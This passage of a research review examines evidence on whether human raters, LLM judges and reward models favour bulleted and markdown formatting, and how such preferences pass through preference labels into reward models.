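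The comparison still doesn't test format alone. Community Alignment had the model write four answers expressing different values, so a bulleted answer and a prose one could give different advice. In the same data, answers that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse, although most annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked. The prose answers may similarly have contained vaguer or less relevant advice.

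Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that at least one of the features active in a pair matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random. Every feature, including the one for paragraphs, matched at least 32 of 5,000 explanations. So some annotators probably knew they were choosing based on format and thought it a good reason, rather than mistaking ease of reading for better content. Others may have been influenced by format without noticing, since people aren't always good at explaining their own choices.

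### Who likes lists, and for what

People can prefer lists on average and still disagree a lot. Annotators in Community Alignment were more divided over paragraphs versus bullets than over any other feature, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs. The spread of individual preferences was 0.42 on the regression's scale, about twice the spread for the next most divisive feature. That feature was also about form, specifically whether a request for a draft gets finished prose or an outline.

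They then adjusted the weight on this one feature for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the annotator's other choices by about 1%. This small but reliable gain suggests that a chatbot could learn from a handful of choices who dislikes bullets.

Caoui's figures imply even more disagreement. The average taste for extra bullets is 0.028, with a standard deviation of 0.248, so if tastes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 45% of people would prefer fewer. This doesn't conflict with the 18%, because wanting fewer bullets isn't the same as wanting none. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed bell curve, because in the 2025 data the site tracked people only within a session, and sessions averaged just 1.2 votes, too few to learn much about any one person's taste.

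Differences between kinds of request look more systematic. In Caoui's results, lists, tables and bold type helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. Tables did little for writing tasks and sometimes hurt. A table is useful for comparing train fares but not for a wedding speech. This pattern would appear if people rewarded formatting when it is useful. It would also appear if they overvalued formatting by the same amount for every kind of request, because the differences in usefulness would remain.

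Movva and colleagues describe only two features as consistently predicting people's choices across datasets, structured formatting and answering the question directly. Many other preferences vary by dataset. Flippant jokes, for instance, help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a collection of preference labels from Anthropic. A developer who mixes several datasets is therefore likely to find that the labels are consistent about lists even where they conflict about tone.

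### Why votes cannot separate a bias from a benefit

The bonus that a regression estimates for a list can be written as

γ = b + m + c,

where b is what the list is worth to the reader, m is how much the reader overrates it, and c comes from other differences that tend to accompany lists, such as better content. The votes reveal only the sum. A γ of 0.10 could mean that lists help by 0.10 and nobody is fooled. It could also mean that lists do harm worth 0.10, that readers overrate them by 0.15, and that bulleted answers happen to have slightly better content, worth 0.05. A million more votes would pin down the total more precisely without favouring either story.

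Regressions on votes can't settle whether people are right to like bullets, since they leave doubt even about whether people like waiting. In the Showdown votes, slower answers did better, which is hard to explain as a taste for waiting. Scale AI suggests that people take the delay as a sign of careful thought, but admits that something unmeasured could be responsible. Caoui found that chatbots built to reason before answering were less popular than their benchmark scores would predict, and attributed this to their slowness, though the Arena data had no response times. Termignon and colleagues expect fast answers to have the advantage.

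Style control has the same limitation. It removes all of γ from a chatbot's score, including any b, so a chatbot loses as much credit for listing museum opening hours as for putting bullets in a letter of condolence. It is reasonable to use the adjusted ranking to estimate which chatbot would win if all of them formatted alike, but that doesn't mean the original votes were mistaken.

LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown. Such a trial could show some voters each answer with its formatting and others the same wording as continuous prose, which would remove c. Showing matched pairs to human judges comes close to this. To separate b from m, LMSYS would also have to check what people got from the answer, for instance by asking them to pick the cheapest fare from the options it described.

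## Whether automated judges and reward models favour formatting more than people do

An early matched-pair test of formatting left people out. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave their pairs of formatted answers and stripped copies, 200 for each feature, to GPT-4 Turbo, acting as an automated judge, and to six open models that score or compare answers. Counting a tie as half a win, the formatted versions won this often:

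| Model | Lists | Bold type |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-model | 93.5% | 97% |
| Skywork-Critic | 88.75% | 99.25% |
| OffsetBias | 84% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.75% | 89.5% |
| FsfairX | 68.5% | 95.5% |
| ArmoRM | 50.5% | 98% |
| Zephyr | 50% | 37.5% |

Developers have long since replaced these models, but the spread in their results still matters. All but GPT-4 Turbo and Zephyr are based on Llama 3 or 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, and the win rates for lists in this group range from 50.5% to 93.5%. With 200 pairs, sampling error is at most about 7 points either way, too small to explain that range. If a preference for lists came directly from pretraining, these models should have shared it, so the training that followed must matter a great deal. For example, OffsetBias is FsfairX with further training meant to remove other biases, and that training raised its win rate for lists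 from 68.5% to 84%.

ArmoRM showed no preference for or against lists, but it chose responses with bold type almost every time. A developer who tested only lists would have wrongly concluded that formatting didn't affect its choices.

Two of the figures for lists conflict with the paper's own breakdown into wins, ties and losses, which gives Zephyr 82% rather than 50% and GPT-4 Turbo 71% rather than 75.75%. That leaves ArmoRM as the only model that clearly favoured neither lists nor plain text. GPT-4 Turbo called 53% of the list pairs a tie, chose the list in 44.5% and chose the plain copy in 2.5%, so when it did pick a winner, it nearly always picked the list. Reward models hardly ever produce ties, because two answers almost never get exactly the same score, so even a tiny preference counts as a win.

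Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people using ordinary preference labels and found that GPT-4 typically had stronger preferences for length, lists and bold type. The answers GPT-4 chose averaged 325 words and those it rejected averaged 239, while the averages for Arena voters were 192 and 160. But GPT-4 and the voters judged different answers from different chatbots, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether their tastes differ.

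### Two studies that also asked people

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each one and used the double-rewrite method to make a structured and a plain version of its answer. Four reward models, three automated judges and a group of paid raters then compared the two rewrites.

The researchers report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model favours the structured version:

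skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0],

where N is the number of pairs, Δsᵢ is the structured version's score minus the plain version's in pair i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and most of the raters disagree:

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ|,

where hᵢ is 1 if most raters chose the structured version and 0 otherwise. A model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If it chose the list in half the pairs and people chose the list in the other half, both would have a skew of 50%, but they would disagree every time.

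Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. People seem to have chosen it about as often, since Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the models' and people's skews for structure as equal. Miscalibration was about 15% for structure, the lowest of the five features they tested, and more than 50% for both jargon and vagueness. Reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. On this evidence, reward models overrate jargon and length by human standards, but not lists.

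Despite their low miscalibration, the reward models were only a little better than chance at identifying the few cases where people preferred the plain answer. If people chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, a model that always chose it would disagree with them in only 10.5%, and a model that chose it at random 89.5% of the time would disagree in about 19%. The reward models disagreed with people in 15%.

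The paper also repeats its prompt for removing flattery where it should print the prompt for removing structure. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt to produce the plain versions, some of them may have kept their lists.

#### Markdown against prose

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, got a very different result. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, each once in markdown and once in plain prose with the same content. Five judges compared the versions in both orders, which cancels any preference for the answer that comes first. Soumik's signed bias score is

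b = P(judge chooses markdown) − P(judge chooses prose),

so it runs from −1 to 1, and a judge that always called a tie would score 0. Counting ties as half, a score of b means that markdown wins (1 + b)/2 of the time.

The scores for favouring markdown were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The order of the answers mattered far less, with scores of at most 0.04 on pairs of identical answers. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter of two answers, though it was one of the judges that most favoured markdown, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the results.

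The preference depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |

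Each figure is based on only ten questions, so small differences mean little. But every judge favoured markdown least in creative writing, where it is least likely to help, so none of them gave markdown the same bonus everywhere. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical topics.

To see whether people shared the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose the answer they would rather read and use from 30 of the pairs. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 73%. GPT-4o, at 53%, was the only judge close to the two people. Soumik concludes that the other four judges are biased.

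### Why the two studies disagree

People chose the structured version about 90% of the time in one study and 57% in the other. The studies differed in almost every way that could matter:

| | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Soumik |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | An answer rewritten to be more structured | Markdown or plain prose |
| Questions | One-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena | Maths, coding, facts, instructions, creative writing |
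| Pairs that people rated | 100 | 30 |
| Raters | Three per pair, from a pool of 300 | The same two for every pair |
| How votes count | Majority of three | Average of single votes |
| Models | Four reward models, three judges | Five judges |

Soumik's human figure is the weaker of the two. The two raters agreed on 53% of the pairs, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement given how often each chose each option. Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 points, which accounts for chance in how these two people voted but not in which people were picked, and tastes vary a lot. In the Community Alignment conversations, an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to bullets, and one such person in a group of two would pull the average down sharply.

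The raters in the larger study had reasons to favour lists. They were instructed to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses" and to justify each choice in detail. When two answers have the same content, layout is the obvious difference to write about. A rater who would normally have called a tie may have picked the list because that choice was easier to explain.

The choice of questions may also have affected the result. A fifth of Soumik's 50 questions asked for creative writing, where people may want markdown even less than the judges did. Soumik doesn't break down the human votes by topic, so we can't tell whether people and judges disagreed on creative writing or on subjects like algebra.

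The way each study counted votes accounts for part of the difference. When Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters reached a majority on structure, about 81% of the votes on average were on the winning side. If that was equally true whichever version won, a single rater chose the structured version about

0.895 × 0.81 + 0.105 × 0.19 ≈ 74%

of the time. So the fairer comparison is 74% with 57%, not 90% with 57%. Allowing for the instructions and for the tastes of two individuals, the human results may not conflict at all. The 74% is also about how often bullets beat paragraphs in Community Alignment, although the answers there could differ in their advice as well. The tiny coefficients for lists on Chatbot Arena measured a different thing, a little more formatting with length held constant.

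Compared with the 74% figure, the reward models no longer match people as closely, and Soumik's judges look less extreme. The reward models chose the structured version about 15 points more often than a single rater did. Over all 50 pairs and both orders, the judges' scores imply that markdown won 88% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 84% with Claude Sonnet 4, 70% with Llama 3.3 and 55% with GPT-4o. Three of the five would still be above 74%.

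### How a slight preference can look like a strong one

Even single votes don't make a fair comparison, because people are much less consistent than models. Suppose people slightly prefer lists and choose them 57% of the time when the content is the same. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that is a bonus of ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would add 0.28 to the score of every list. If the two versions of each answer were otherwise identical, the list would win every pair, and the model's skew would be 100%.

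Real pairs aren't quite identical, so other small differences also move the score. If those differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a list with a bonus of β wins with probability

Φ(β/s),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With a bonus of 0.28 and an s of 1, the list wins 61% of the time. With an s of 0.2, it wins 92%. The same preference looks much stronger when researchers match the pairs more carefully. This may be one reason why bold type, which is easy to remove without changing anything else, produced win rates above 95% in four of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

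Soumik ran the judges at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same verdict each time. A judge that slightly prefers markdown will then choose it again and again, while a person with the same preference will sometimes choose the other answer. Majority voting makes the human verdicts more consistent and so narrows the gap, which is one argument for Bharadwaj and colleagues' way of counting. With thirty raters per pair instead of three, even a mild preference would make nearly every majority go the same way.

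For reward models, a better comparison would average σ(Δsᵢ) over all pairs to get the predicted share of single votes for the structured version, then compare that with the share it actually won. For judges, researchers could sample many verdicts on each pair at a higher temperature, or read out the probability the judge assigns to each choice. Neither study did this, so we know that some judges chose markdown more often than people did, but not whether their preference for it was stronger.

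The difference still matters for training. Suppose a developer used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label pairs like the 30 that people rated. A reward model trained on labels that favour markdown 97% of the time would learn a bonus of about 3.5 for markdown, more than twelve times the 0.28 it would learn from labels that favour it 57% of the time. The reward model would therefore learn a strong preference for markdown even if the judge's own preference was slight.

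### What a gap shows and what a match leaves open

In a matched pair, the answers have the same content, so the bonus that people give a list is just b + m, its worth to the reader plus the amount by which people overrate it. Write the model's bonus as

b + m + t,

where t is whatever the model adds. A gap between models and people is a measure of t.

If the gap t between the model's bonus for lists and people's is large, people's taste for lists can't fully explain the model's. The extra preference could come from pretraining or a quirk of the labels. It may also partly reflect disagreement between two groups of people, because the raters in these experiments didn't produce the labels that trained the models. But as long as people don't underrate lists, at least t of the model's bonus is unjustified.

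If t is zero, we learn only that the model favours lists as much as people do. Suppose both choose the list 74% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of about 1.05, and a test of what readers get out of the two versions puts the list's real value at 0.2. Then 0.85 of the 1.05 bonus is unjustified, but the model would still pass Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, which takes the human rate as its standard.

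The match between the reward models and the raters may also be a coincidence. Structured answers won 65.5% of the time in the Skywork labels used to train the reward models, much less often than raters chose them in the experiment. The researchers suggest that people notice structure more when little else differs. The reward models may have ended up near 90% for an unrelated reason, which is that their choices are so consistent.

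### Whether formatting can outweigh mistakes

A preference for formatting does limited harm when the answers are equally good. It would be much worse if formatting could get a wrong answer rated above a right one, and there is older evidence that something like this happens with style in general. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji found in 2023 that answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. However, that finding is about length and grammar rather than formatting.

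Zhang and colleagues give two examples that involve formatting. In one, the question is how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers correctly give about 148.5 metres. GPT-4 first preferred the one with more rigorous notation, but switched to the other when the researchers put parts of it in bold. In the second example, about the last word anyone will ever say, bold type and a numbered list had the same effect. In both cases, formatting outweighed a modest difference in quality rather than a mistake. The examples are also hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

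Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, made a stronger claim about style, again with models that are now old. They had judges rate answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall. Across the chatbots they tested, the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall one, at 0.999 on average over four judges. The correlation was 0.881 for correctness and only 0.114 for conciseness. The style correlation could be this high even if style didn't drive the overall ratings, because a judge that likes an answer may give it high marks for style too, and chatbots that write well may also tend to be right.

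Their other experiment changed the answers of one chatbot and measured how much of its score it lost:

| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o mini, penalised sarcasm seven times as heavily as a false statement, which is hard to defend. But it is a small model and may have missed many of the errors, which is a different fault from detecting them and still preferring the nicer answer. None of the changes tested lists or headings, although compressing an answer probably removed some.

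A comparison of leaderboards in the same paper bears more directly on people. Across eight chatbots, scores on a benchmark that uses an automated judge had correlations of 0.51 and 0.40 with two benchmarks that have known correct answers. Scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with the same two benchmarks. People's votes followed correctness more closely than the judge's scores did, which suggests that something other than correctness influences judges more than it influences people. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only eight chatbots.

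#### Right but plain against wrong but formatted

*RM-Bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that sets correctness against style in about 1,330 prompts, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward modelling. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best available at the time struggled to beat chance (50% accuracy) on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Style therefore affected these models' scores about as much as correctness did. Most of the hard comparisons also make the wrong answer longer, so markdown can explain only part of the effect. The benchmark has no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would have avoided this error.

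A newer test separates formatting from length better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started from pairs of answers that people had already compared. They removed attractive formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible, and left out pairs in which the rejected answer was more than twice as long. They then measured how many of a model's correct verdicts became wrong:

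| Kind of model | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Four strong general models used as judges | 12–22% |
| Three smaller or older general models | 22–42% |
| Four models trained specifically as judges | 36–62% |
| Seven reward models | 20–50% |

Formatting was one of the most powerful of the twelve cues tested. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest judges, formatting overturned 22.1% of correct verdicts, more than any other cue. Adding citations to the worse answer overturned 3.1%.

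The Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which also appears in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, was in the group whose preference for structure matched people's. When the formatting moved to the worse answer, 46.8% of its correct judgments became wrong. For a newer Skywork model built on the same Llama model but trained on more and better preference data, only 20.4% did. Evidently, a reward model's preference for lists can match people's while formatting still overrides quality in its judgments far more than necessary.

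The results also cast doubt on the RM-Bench evidence that a reward model built from a chat model relies more on formatting than one built from a base model. Zhou and colleagues tested one of each, both from Llama 3.1 8B. Formatting overturned similar shares of correct verdicts, 35.2% for the chat-based model and 38.4% for the base-based one. Length overturned 38.2% for the chat-based model and 31.8% for the other. The gap on RM-Bench may therefore be due more to length than to markdown.

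Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check that the better answer was still better after the changes, and dropped the pairs that failed. This left 304 of the 500 formatting pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured markdown more than any other judge in Soumik's study, so it probably rejected many pairs because the new formatting biased its judgement. That would leave the easier pairs and make every model look more robust than it is.

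Two other things, however, make the figures overstate how much more judges and reward models favour formatting than people do. Nobody asked people to compare the altered pairs, and some people might have changed their minds too, with good reason if the alteration made steps in the better answer hard to follow. A judge may also change its verdict when it sees the same pair again, and the test counts that as an effect of formatting. This matters little for reward models, whose scores don't vary, but it could account for a sizeable part of the 12% to 22% for strong judges.

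### Judges released in 2026

None of the models in these tests is recent. Soumik ran the five judges between April and June 2025, and the strongest judges that Zhou and colleagues tested also date from 2025. Tests of other biases show that judges' preferences can change quickly from one generation to the next.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five general models released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They measured the effect of a cue by its excess,

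E = (share of verdicts that change when the cue is added) − (share that change when the same prompt is simply sent again).

This removes the random changes that Zhou and colleagues' test leaves in. Swapping the order of the answers had an excess of 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges, but at most 6 for the 2026 judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalised it. Emotional tone and invented citations still swayed the 2026 judges as much as the older ones.

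Formatting wasn't among the nine biases Lukassen and colleagues tested, and their results don't clearly suggest how newer judges would treat it. Newer judges may have stopped rewarding bullets, or even begun to mark them down, if bullets are like padding, but the preference may be as strong as ever if they are more like tone. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Guiming Hardy Chen and others in which rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models, so a judge that formatting no longer influenced might be less like people than earlier judges were.

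They also tested eight models of a newer kind, which developers use as cheap judges and which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, showed no preference for longer answers in an earlier study that they cite, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the worse answer was more elaborately written. Elaborate writing isn't the same as formatting, but the result suggests that style still influences cheap judges. Their probabilities would make it easy to measure how strongly they favour a list, as well as how often.

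*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to search for biases in another that acts as a judge. The searching model rewrites the worse answer in a pair to emphasise some feature, such as novelty. If the judge then makes more mistakes, the feature goes on a list of known biases. Across seven open models, the biases found raised error rates by 6.9 points on average. That average covers dozens of features, so it doesn't show how much formatting contributed. The rule for accepting a bias is also lenient, because any increase in errors counts and a feature with no effect could pass by chance.

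Tests of formatting bias in a 2026 judge should try formatting on the better answer as well as the worse one. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a cue the judge penalises does no damage when it appears in the worse answer, and may even make the judge look more accurate. Zhou and colleagues add formatting only to the worse answer, so a judge that penalises lists would pass their test easily but still mark down good instructions for being numbered.

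Such a test needn't be expensive. Soumik has released the 50 pairs of markdown and prose answers in both orders. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, running all 100 comparisons once would cost less than a dollar with any of their 2026 judges. Human raters would cost more. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid theirs a dollar per comparison, so twenty votes on each of the 50 pairs would cost about $1,000 before fees.

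## Whether preference labels carry the taste for lists into models

Raters' mistakes can explain why reward models favour lists only if reward models can learn that preference from labels that favour lists, and if the labels favour lists because raters mistook ease of reading for quality. Experiments on training data support the first claim well, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

### A hundred pairs can be enough

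Zhang and colleagues tested the first claim by controlling what the preference data contained. They started with UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored four language models' answers to each prompt. They kept 71,600 pairs with clearly different scores, then deleted those that contained the formatting under test. They then added a few artificial pairs, each made of a real answer with a list and a copy with the list formatting removed, and always labelled the version with the list as the winner. They did the same for bold type.

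They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3, and tested it on 200 matched pairs for each kind of formatting:

| Artificial pairs added for that format | List chosen | Bold type chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% of the data | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

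If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs, the smallest set of list pairs had about 100 and the largest about 1,000. The first 100 raised the win rate by 20.5 points, and the next 900 added only 8. The true percentages may be somewhat higher, because deleting formatted pairs made the dataset smaller.

When trained without any list examples, the reward model showed no preference for lists. This counts against the idea that reward models inherit the preference from the chat models they are built on. The Llama model used lists in 67.5% of its answers to one set of test prompts, so if the preference were inherited, the reward model should have favoured lists even without list examples. Other starting models could behave differently.

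With no bold examples in the data, bold type still won 57.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting examples doesn't fully remove a bias, but the leftover preference for bold may have been chance. The figure is barely outside the margin of error, which is about 7 points. In a later run, they deleted every pair containing lists or bold type, and the reward model chose bold type 49.0% of the time and lists 52.5%.

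When Zhang and colleagues instead left the formatted pairs in, the reward model chose lists 92.5% of the time and bold type 89.0%. Deleting the pairs also made the dataset much smaller, which could in principle have weakened the preference. But the first experiment also started from a filtered dataset, and adding a hundred list pairs restored much of the preference. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that labels can teach a reward model to prefer lists.

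#### Why so few pairs were enough

The artificial pairs were unusually effective at teaching the bias. Both answers in a pair had the same content, so the reward model could learn to score the chosen one higher only by favouring the list, whereas with an ordinary pair it can do so by getting better at judging content. The filtered data also had no pairs in which prose beat a list, so no examples countered the bias. Real collections have many pairs in which prose wins, and it would probably take far more than a hundred biased labels to have the same effect on a model trained on them.

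The test pairs, like the artificial training pairs, were made by removing the list formatting from a real answer, so the reward model may have learned partly to give lower scores to damaged lists. Testing it on answers written as prose from the start would show how much of the effect remains.

### How far real labels favour lists

Nobody designed UltraFeedback to favour lists, yet a reward model trained on it chose them 92.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues counted how often lists appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of four collections. The last column is an estimate of how often the list won when only one answer had one:

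| Collection | Who labelled it | Preferred answers with lists | Rejected answers with lists | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Site visitors | 38.8% | 31.7% | 58% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 34.5% | 27.9% | 58% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 61.7% | 50.0% | 62% |
| RLHFlow | People and models | 15.0% | 10.8% | 59% |

If a share p of preferred answers and a share u of rejected ones have lists, and the format of one answer says nothing about the format of the other, the list's win rate is

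p(1 − u) / [p(1 − u) + u(1 − p)].

The true rates are probably higher. Some prompts call for a list, so both answers tend to have one, which leaves fewer pairs where only one answer does. Those pairs must account for the whole gap in list use between preferred and rejected answers. If UltraFeedback had half as many of them as the formula assumes, the answer with the list would win about 65% of the time.

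All four collections favour lists, whoever labelled them. Even a modest preference like this could produce a 92.5% win rate for lists in a reward model, because the model's choices are so consistent.

#### People's labels and GPT-4's

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's labels favour lists about as much as Arena visitors' votes do, but in AlpacaEval they favour lists more. The two collections differ more sharply on bold type, which appears in 42.8% of preferred and 16.8% of rejected answers in AlpacaEval, but in only 3.2% and 2.6% in UltraFeedback. The relative gap in UltraFeedback is smaller than in the Arena votes, where the figures are 7.6% and 4.5%.

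GPT-4's instructions may explain part of this. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 just chose the better answer. In UltraFeedback, it gave each answer separate scores for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this drew its attention away from format.

But AlpacaEval is unusual in that every pair compares an answer from one of 258 models with an answer from GPT-4. If GPT-4's answers usually won, the "preferred" column mostly reflects how GPT-4 writes. This would be an extreme case of the confounding that gave lists a 61% win rate in the earlier example.

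### Comparing reward models with their training data

If labels pass on their preferences, a reward model should favour the features that are more common in its preferred training answers. Zhang and colleagues' figures allow this check for two of the models they tested. FsfairX learned from the RLHFlow collection and Zephyr from UltraFeedback. In the table, "label gap" is the percentage of preferred answers with a feature minus the percentage of rejected ones:

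| Feature | RLHFlow label gap | FsfairX chooses it | UltraFeedback label gap | Zephyr chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +4.2 | 68.5% | +6.6 | 50% or 82% |
| Bold type | +0.7 | 95.5% | +0.5 | 37.5% |
| Links | +0.3 | 64.5% | +0.9 | 58% |
| Affirmative tone, such as "Sure" | +0.4 | 59.5% | −0.8 | 21% |
| Emoji | −0.1 | 15% | +0.1 | 26.5% |
| Exclamation marks | −0.5 | 28.5% | −1.5 | 72% |

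FsfairX's preferences match the direction of its labels on all six features, which would happen once in 64 tries if each direction were a coin toss. The strength of its preferences is harder to explain. Lists and bold type were both nearly 40% more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, but FsfairX favored bold type almost every time and lists only about two-thirds of the time.

Zephyr's preferences match its training labels much less closely. They point in the same direction as the labels for links and affirmative tone, but in the opposite direction for bold type, emoji and exclamation marks. The result for lists is unclear because the paper gives two conflicting figures. Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's preference for exclamation marks as consistent with its training data, but exclamation marks were less common in the preferred answers.

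Zephyr is also a chatbot rather than an ordinary reward model. It was trained directly on preference labels, and its "reward" for an answer is how much that training raised the answer's probability. This may reflect the labels less faithfully than an ordinary reward model's scores do. So labels can set the direction of a preference, but the starting model and the training method probably affect whether the preference appears and how strong it is.

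### The correlations behind the 65.5% figure

The 65.5% win rate for structured answers comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had GPT-4o mark which answers in the 2,500 Skywork pairs were lists. The preference for jargon was much weaker, with the answer that used more jargon winning 54.4% of comparable pairs.

They then calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the choice between two answers, using people's choices on the matched pairs, a reward model's choices on the same pairs, and the original training labels. Averaged over five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. They conclude that reward models rely too heavily on surface features.

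That average is misleading for lists, because people disliked some of the other features, such as extra length and jargon. The paper shows the values for structure only as points on a chart, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. If every matched pair has one structured answer, and the answers appear in random order, the correlation is

r = 2p − 1,

where p is how often the structured answer wins. Reward models chose it 89.5% of the time and the majority of raters about as often, so both correlations should be near 0.79. If some of the supposedly plain answers kept their lists, the plotted values would be different.

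For the training labels, p is 0.655, which gives 0.31 among pairs with exactly one structured answer. The correlation over all pairs is lower, because pairs with two lists or none say nothing about structure. It is

r = (2p − 1)√d,

where d is the share of pairs with exactly one structured answer. If d were 0.4, r would be about 0.20.

A reward model's choices therefore follow structure much more closely than its training labels do. On the matched pairs, however, people's choices follow structure just as closely as the model's, so this difference doesn't show that the model amplifies people's preference for structure.

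Lists may win less often in ordinary pairs than in matched pairs simply because the content of ordinary pairs differs too. Single raters chose the structured version in roughly 74% of matched pairs, a bonus of about 1.05 in log-odds. In ordinary pairs, a rater with exactly the same taste for lists will often choose the prose response because its content is better. If differences in content follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 2 in log-odds, the same bonus makes lists win only about 65.5% of the time, as in Skywork.

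In that case, a reward model that judged content well would learn a bonus of 1.05 from the labels, while one that used only the format would learn the 0.64 estimated earlier. The labels alone could then explain the strong preference for lists on matched pairs. But if lists in the Skywork pairs also tended to have better content, the bonus would be smaller.

GPT-4o also recorded whether each prompt asked for a list, explicitly or implicitly. Splitting the 65.5% by that label would show whether lists won mainly when the prompt asked for one. If so, much of the bonus would be justified for those prompts, and the mistake would be applying it to all prompts.

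### Whether the labels record a mistake

None of these results shows that the labels favour lists because people found them easy to read. In the injection experiment, the researchers decided that the list should always win. The UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4 rather than from hurried human readers. GPT-4 may have learned the preference from human raters during its training, but its labels don't show whether it did.

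Even the Skywork labels are only partly human, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists Skywork as a mixture of datasets labelled by people and by language models. One of Skywork's sources, HelpSteer2, has human labels, but its preference version contains only about 9,000 pairs, compared with roughly 80,000 in Skywork. Unless people also labelled much of the rest, the 65.5% figure mostly reflects models' choices.

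The Arena votes came from people, but they compared more than 70 chatbots of very different ability, so confounding could explain why they favour lists. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that even strong reward models are biased towards the styles of particular language models. Reward models would show this bias if they used style to recognise the better language model, though it could have other causes.

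The estimate that raters reward predictable text comes closer to a test of the heuristic, but it measured familiar wording and not lists.

#### What careful labelling looks like

If haste produces the preference for lists, careful labelling should reduce it. HelpSteer3-Preference is an example of careful labelling. More than 6,400 annotators compared over 40,000 pairs of answers, with three to five people judging each pair independently. They could choose from six grades of preference or reject both answers, and had to justify their choice in one or two sentences. Wang and colleagues encouraged them to check claims online but banned them from using language models.

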